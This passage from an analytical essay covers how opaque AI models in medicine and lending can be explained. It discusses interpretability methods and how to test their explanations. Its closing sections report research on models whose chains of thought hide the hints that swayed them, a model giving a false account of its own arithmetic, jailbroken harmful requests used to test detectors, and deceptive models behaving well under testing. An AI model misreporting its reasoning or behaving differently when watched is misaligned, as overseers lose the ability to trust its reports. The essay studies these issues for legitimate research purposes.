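Unlike a drug's mechanism, a model's may change over time. In a recent reply to the drug analogy, *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) distinguishes locked systems, whose algorithms stay fixed after training, from adaptive systems, which keep changing as they receive new data. By the time a doctor uses an adaptive system, it may differ from the version tested in the trial. Stier adds that even a locked system may become unpredictable if it can search new databases for information.

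Stier also objects that a system's success in a population doesn't establish that it will succeed for a particular patient. The same is true of lithium, since a doctor cannot know from a trial whether her next patient will respond. Stier thinks this gap matters little when doctors understand the mechanism even approximately, and becomes dangerous when they know nothing about it. But the long use of lithium suggests that they can often manage the risk by watching how each patient responds. This is harder when a model gives a single prediction and the doctor may never learn whether it was wrong.

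A more practical answer to the objection about updates is to test new versions before doctors use them. US law has allowed for this since December 2022. A manufacturer can send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, a "predetermined change control plan". If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asked for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also recommended that manufacturers report how well a device works for different groups of patients.

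The FDA does not require manufacturers to explain how a neural network reaches each output, so its approach is close to London's. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires somewhat more. High-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices, must be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but the Act does not require a full account of their internal computations.

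A plan for updates protects patients only if doctors also hear about the changes that matter to them. A doctor may have learned from experience that a model misses a certain kind of fracture. If the manufacturer fixes this but makes the model slightly worse at something else without telling her, she will keep double-checking the wrong cases, even though the new version has passed every test in the plan.

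Keeping a model the same is also risky, because patients and diseases change. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when doctors knew very little about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the available treatments had changed and doctors understood the disease much better, so relying on the same model without an independent test was harder to justify. A drug trial can also become outdated, but seldom within a year.

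### Reliability and the single patient

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a conclusion similar to London's, but they start from a problem with explanations. Suppose a network classifies moles, and engineers build a second program to show how much a mole's size, shape and colour affected the result. A doctor may look at the second program's output and believe she now understands the network. But she can't see how the second program works either, so she now has the same problem with that program.

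Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that doctors are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the judgment of experts. For example, a doctor may believe the chemotherapy dose that a program recommends if enough evidence of these kinds shows that the program is reliable.

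On the formal version of the view, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how likely they are to be trustworthy, and for which patients. Durán and Jongsma say that their view doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. These two statements are difficult to reconcile. In *Response to our reviewers*, they reported that the most prominent worry among commentators concerned the merits of their view as an alternative to transparency.

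Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the result and want to keep the baby safe. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) finds some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still sees reasons for fear. Patients may also be owed reasons for a decision, however accurate it is. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that explainability isn't always necessary in medicine, but argues that procedural fairness requires it when AI helps to allocate scarce care.

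One response is to attach an explanation to each decision. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that existing methods were unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. A common method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If the map highlights a patch of lung, the doctor still can't tell whether the network responded to a tumour or a smudge there.

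Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that these explanations can help even though they only approximate what a network does. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had saliency maps. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed. Those people gained at least a little process knowledge, although Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found no benefit, or even worse decisions.

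Explanations may be more useful to people who examine many cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit AI systems and catch their flaws. An auditor who saw the same smudge highlighted in hundreds of scans would have good reason to suspect a fault. She could then warn doctors, who would be in a position much like Cleo's.

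### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning think doctors need more than accuracy scores and explanations of single decisions. They propose "institutional explanations", which cover the designers' goals, how they chose the data, how they worked with doctors, how they tested the system in practice, and who will check it later. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a patient trusts a surgeon because of the training, certificates, peer oversight and professional codes behind the surgeon, and the consent form is useful only because she already has that trust. In the same way, a doctor has little reason to believe an accuracy score if she does not trust the people who produced it.

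They apply this to the pneumonia case, arguing that an explanation of a single prediction would only have told doctors that asthma was the most important factor, which the doctors already found baffling. They say the doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would get the usual care. That is useful to know, but the history doesn't support the claim that a readable model would not have helped. The researchers recognised the danger because they could read the rule, and someone had to notice the problem before an institution could explain it.

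An institutional explanation describes how people made and tested a model, not how the model reaches its outputs. It can support a doctor's purpose-based trust by describing what the model is for, and it can make a performance record more believable. It can also support institution-based trust, which rests on rules, professions and sanctions. It provides process knowledge only if someone at the institution has that knowledge.

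Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had completed a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors urged her to have another round because a machine learning system predicted that it would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, when it was last evaluated, or what factors it had based the prediction on. A good institutional explanation would have answered the first three questions, but answering the last would have required knowing how the model worked.

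## What interpretability researchers can learn about a network's reasoning

The doctors who recommended another round of chemotherapy could not say which factors lay behind the system's prediction. A researcher with white-box access might have found out, and the case for secondhand process-based trust assumes that for some networks an expert can. Someone who has process knowledge of a network should be able to do four things:

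1. Name the intermediate quantities that the network computes on the way from input to output.
2. Say how those quantities combine to produce the output.
3. Predict what the output would be if one of them changed.
4. State the range of inputs for which all of this holds.

The dairy pump's designer could do all four, and without the fourth, the operator would not have known when to take over from the automatic mode.

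### Probes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers called MLPs, built from the units described earlier, work on each token separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

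A probe reads one property from these lists. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network registers that a passage is in French. She runs French and non-French passages through it, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, p, is a list of numbers as long as the activations. For a new passage with activations x, she computes:

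score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that scores a network's internal activations for a chosen property, such as whether the input text is French. A high score suggests that it is. Probing takes little compute, but it finds only properties that someone thought to look for. It also shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it, just as a bank's file may contain an applicant's postcode that the credit-scoring rule ignores.

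### Many concepts in the same neurons

Researchers need probes because most of a network's units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

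Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a network represents three concepts as these pairs of activations:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only concept A is present, the probe for A gives 1 and the probes for B and C each give −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative scores picks out the right concept. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The probes for A and B then each give about 0.5, and the probe for C gives −1. When all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. This risk is small because most concepts are absent from most texts. Neither neuron represents a single concept, since the first responds to all three and the second to two.

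The meaning lies in the directions A, B and C, which researchers call features. To find features without knowing in advance what they are, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. It computes:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations from the original network. Each feature i has a list of weights eᵢ that detects it, a constant bᵢ, and a direction dᵢ of length 1. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as in the probe. The number fᵢ says how strongly the feature is active, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from its features. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

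loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises lost information. The second penalises having many features active at once. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every text, and nobody could read the result. If λ were very large, it would leave every feature at zero. The number of features, n, is usually much larger than the number of neurons.

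A person or another program then reads the texts in which each feature is most active and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas". In October 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in its interpretability publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that it had used this method to extract many features from a one-layer transformer. By March 2025, its researchers had trained a related tool with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was then selling.

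### Changing an activation

Features and probes describe what is present in a network. To find out what the network uses, researchers change something inside it and see how the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations. She then runs it on a second input, replacing some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the saved activations she inserted carry information that matters to the answer.

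*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer through Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found features for Texas that were active on this prompt, and features for California that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, without changing the word "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". They also found direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the network had both the two-step route and the shortcut.

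### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use patching to test whether particular features matter, but they first have to choose which of 30 million features to test. Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs to suggest candidates. The procedure starts with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder learns to rebuild a set of activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.

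The substitute matches the original only roughly. One test used a small 18-layer model and left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. On the remaining prompts, the substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that supply whatever the features missed. They also fix the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The substitute's activations then match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both explain that newer work with these methods has the same limit.

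With everything else fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target t. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It then contributes 2 to the Austin feature's input. If a feature that promotes capitals contributes another 1, and nothing else contributes, the total input is 3. A graph of all these contributions can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by a fifth.

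What remains can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. They then intervene on those groups in the original network to see whether the diagram predicts what happens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to a small Google model that accepts images as well as text, and it also relies on human experts to derive the final diagram.

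### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good example because everyone knows the right answer and the rule for reaching it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found that the network works along parallel paths instead of using the method taught in schools.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the features in the middle of each path "lookup tables" because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The two results then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that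 is closest to 92.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features, setting each group to the negative of its normal activation. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the features on the last-digit path became less active, while those for the size of the sum were mostly unaffected. The model confidently answered 98, which fits the diagram if the network had in effect added 9 to 9, giving a last digit of 8, and kept the rough size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The experiments therefore support separate paths more strongly than any exact rule for what happens when one path fails.

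After the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph for this answer contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers explain the mismatch by the model having learned to add and to describe addition in different ways. Its descriptions imitate the explanations in its training data, which people wrote about their own methods. Anyone who believed the model's account would expect damage to the computation to produce 85, from a forgotten carry, rather than 98 or 91.

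The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of citations that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The mechanism they had found in sums thus helped them predict the effect of a change in another kind of text.

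### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to pin down, that their published examples come from the successes, and that even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. The estimate is based on the researchers' own satisfaction and covers only the prompts they chose, so a user can't infer from it how likely it is that anyone could explain the answer she has just received. Even when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture for one prompt, and more time to test it.

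Some of the failures have known causes. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they leave out why the network attended to some parts of the text rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active just after the letter B, but omitted the only interesting step, which was how the network had identified 1945 as correct. In another case, they gave the model a request for malicious code written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

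These are poor results for anyone hoping to explain a chatbot in general, but they matter less for a network that does one thing. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers, worked out the algorithms it used, and reported that they had fully verified it. They then copied it into a larger network, trained that network on both addition and subtraction, and found that it reused the copied part for both. Developers may be able to use this method to build components that experts can understand completely, as long as the task is as narrow and well defined as arithmetic.

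### Words a model is ready to say

The most extensive results of 2026 come from a different method, the Jacobian lens, which translates a network's internal activations into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Claude Opus 4.6. All four are commercial models from Anthropic and are much larger than a one-layer transformer.

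The lens starts from a table of rates for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of activations for a token at layer ℓ, and h(final) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Each entry in the table measures how much one number in the final list rises when one number in the earlier list rises slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a list of activations, they multiply it by the averaged table and convert the result into a score for every word, using the conversion the network itself applies after its last layer. Because of the averaging, the highest-scoring words are those the activations tend to make the model say, now or later, in texts of all kinds. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't need a researcher to pick the property in advance. It also doesn't require training millions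 of features.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider component of the activations for the ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random guessing would almost never produce the matching answer, so the researchers had found something the network uses.

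In another case, Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top in successive layers. These are the intermediate results and the answer, in the order of the calculation. The lens doesn't show how the network got 21 from 4 and 17, whereas the attribution graph for 36 and 59 did explain that kind of step.

The words on the list account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the network's activations, but much of its multi-step reasoning depends on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token over a wide band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and pick answers out of a passage. The removal reduced accuracy on mathematics problems much less if the model wrote out a chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues think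 the written steps replaced results the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. If so, those steps were part of how the model reached its answer, unlike the account of carrying the 1, which it wrote after answering.

However, the lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for its task, and it can miss one that the model is using. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of about equal length, which requires tracking the length of each line. It broke its lines in the right places, but line lengths appeared in the lens only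 when a question depended on them. These experiments used eight and eleven passages respectively, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Gurnee and colleagues liken this set of words to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache questioned one of Anthropic's researchers over several rounds while the work was in progress, and the report changed partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). An expert who wants to know how a model reached an answer can use the lens without taking a view on consciousness.

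### How much of this is process knowledge

Researchers have made the most progress in naming intermediate quantities. They can find representations of Texas, a spider or a sum ending in 5 inside a commercial model, but the names are often too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues at first judged from example texts alone that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. They could correct this because they had plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a check that is impossible for a feature labelled "refusal" or "risk". They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so what a person would call one concept was spread over several features. The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token.

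Attribution graphs are better than the lens at showing how the quantities combine. The lens can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing what the network does with them. A graph shows the connections, but only those that run through the features identified in the network, and not those that determine where attention goes.

Researchers predict the effect of a change inside a network correctly far more often than chance, but they are wrong far more often than an engineer would accept. When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a chosen rhyme word while Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing 25 poems, the line ended in that word in 70 per cent of cases. Gurnee and colleagues tried a harder test, making the same exchange, for example China for France, across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192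 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. These tests concern deliberate changes inside the network, and whether they show that the explanation is true of the network is a separate problem.

The methods fall furthest short in the range of inputs they cover. An attribution graph covers one prompt. The account of addition covers more because Ameisen and colleagues could run every two-digit sum, and the small adder that Quirke and colleagues built does only arithmetic. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging one concept for another usually failed when the original was only weakly present in the lens beforehand, so a researcher can tell in advance where a prediction is doubtful. But for any given task, they have no way to predict whether the network will use the part of its activations that the lens can read.

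This matters for the credit union because its loan officers need to know about applicants nobody has examined yet. A good attribution graph of the baker's application might let an expert tell Cleo why the network turned the baker down. But the expert would have to know what the network does with applicants in general to give her the warning that helped her, which was that the network favours everyone who works at the mill.

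## How an explanation of a network can be tested

An expert who tells Cleo that the network favours mill workers is stating a hypothesis about a calculation that nobody designed. Other experts can test whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that the network really computes what the explanation describes; unique, meaning that no other explanation fits equally well; and complete, meaning that it leaves little out. Researchers have no accepted measure of faithfulness or completeness, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field.

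An explanation can pass a common test of faithfulness and still fail on the other counts, as a tiny example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. In lending terms, suppose a network has two internal units, A and B. Each is 1 if the applicant has long service and 0 if not, and the network approves the loan if at least one of them is 1. A researcher proposes that the network decides through A alone. She tests this by holding B at 0 and running every kind of applicant, and the decisions stay the same. But the same test supports an explanation that mentions only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. To see that both are incomplete, she has to change one unit at a time and compare the network's decision with what each explanation predicts:

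| Change | Network | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0, long service | approve | reject | approve |
| Set B to 0, long service | approve | approve | reject |
| Set A to 1, short service | approve | approve | reject |
| Set B to 1, short service | approve | reject | approve |

Each explanation is wrong in two of the four cases, and only an explanation that includes both units is right in all four. Researchers can run every test on two units, but a large network has far too many combinations to try.

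### Readable features in random networks

One way to test a feature's label is to check whether it predicts when the feature is active. A label can pass this test without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model write a label for each feature, then use the label to judge whether the right words in a passage had been marked as activating the feature.

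In the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained version. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the labels then did little better than guessing. The random copies were very bad at predicting text, so their readable features were not evidence of skill. Heap and colleagues suspect that the patterns come from the text itself, because language is highly structured and even a random calculation may preserve much of that structure. The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a similar mistake in neuroscience, where a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon.

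Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores for labels aren't enough. They accept that some features reflect what a network has learned. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random copies still responded to only one word or a few.

Defenders of interpretability can also point to interventions. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a random network could not do. But interventions also need good controls. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing.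 The effect also carried over to reworded and new questions.

The model needed these neurons to answer questions about capitals, but it didn't use them to tell Paris from Stockholm. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. Without this test, an expert might have concluded that they held the model's knowledge of capitals. Cutting the power to the dairy pump would likewise stop the milk, even though the power cable doesn't set the pump's rate. The swap from Texas to California is better evidence because it produced the specific answer the explanation predicted, whereas damage alone would only have disrupted the original answer.

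### Eighty-five circuits for one rule

To find out whether an explanation is unique, researchers would ideally try all the alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including:

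(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

Both formulas always give the right output, but they compute it differently. When x and y are both 1, both bracketed steps equal 1 in the upper formula and 0 in the lower one.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for circuits, the parts that produce a given behaviour, and found 85 that each matched the whole network's output perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers then started with two formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the steps in each. Both formulas fitted the network, in 159 ways altogether, and each fit passed a test that changed the steps and the matching neurons together.

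When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for models that do many things, but the reduction levelled off after four rules.

Méloux and colleagues themselves defend interpretability by suggesting that people may not need a unique explanation of a network if the one they have lets them predict and control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. They also acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why.

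*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves mathematically that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. Yavuz found examples in three models with about one to two billion weights, using questions that require an intermediate step. In one riddle, the model has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can name the villain, Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character into the model as it processed the riddle, the model usually answered with the intermediate step, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only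 after looking at some of the results.

Whether this matters to Cleo depends on how the rival explanations differ. If two circuits in different places both detect that an applicant works at the mill, she needs the same warning either way. If the network favours mill workers according to one explanation and long service according to another, she needs to know which is right before she sees the baker's application. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some reassurance, since it found that circuits with different parts could do interchangeable work in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

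The results in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) are less reassuring. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The search for circuits used 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of these gave a usable result. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the network responsible and how spread out the circuit was. Two statements picked at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

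Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, pairs differed 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. So the circuits carried some information, but two competent analysts could still give contradictory accounts. The circuits also behaved differently when tested, so they weren't simply the same mechanism found in different places. Mahale varied the search settings, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs, which may explain why the findings differ. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task.

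Researchers can respond by looking for explanations that stay the same when the details of the search change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit, and tries to guarantee stability against such changes. But a stable explanation may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs. Cleo needs an explanation that applies to applicants in general and is still specific to lending.

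### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders leave out many of a network's concepts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts (*The Urgency of Interpretability*). On that estimate, the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them.

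Researchers usually measure how well an autoencoder's features rebuild the network's activations, but an autoencoder can do fairly well on this measure and still miss most of the true features. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

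Another test is whether the features contain the information needed for a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B model and 4,046 training examples, including harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful. The most important test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

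A simple probe on the network's activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The best single feature did worse, even on the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

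They also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its score fell by only 0.0009 on the training examples but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered for the training examples but mattered more for unfamiliar ones, where a user most needs an explanation. Training the autoencoder further on chats reduced the drop on unfamiliar examples only to 0.039.

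The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. The features had exposed a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could catch such problems about as well. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that most of the negative results concern concepts researchers had already chosen, and that the method is strongest at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. If they are right, sparse autoencoders may help an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a network, even if a probe is better at watching for a known fault.

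### The model's own account

A chain of thought is an explanation that takes much less work to get. It covers whatever the user has just asked, and she can read it without an expert. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the written steps can also help the model reach its answer. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 shows that a model's account of its own method can be false.

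Researchers test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

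*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar test of 12 models with published weights. In 10,506 cases, a misleading hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of these cases, only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Their chains of thought mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, far more often than in the 2025 test, but the two tests used different models, so the figures don't establish a trend. A reader who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases.

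These tests can catch a model leaving out one known influence, but they can't show that the rest of its account is true. A chain of thought might mention that the baker's trade counted against her and still misstate how much. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at cases where models had written plainly illogical steps without admitting it. The researchers asked the models to check those steps in separate chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in each of its 13 confirmed cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models know when they are cheating. But it also wrongly flagged 40 other questions in a set of 69, so it may have flagged steps too readily.

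Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

### Will interpretability become reliable?

Amodei and his critics agree about many of these limits but not about how far researchers can overcome them. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He thought interpretability mattered because a deceptive model would behave well when tested, so its behaviour would be poor evidence of its aims. He also noted that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which can rule out using a model nobody understands.

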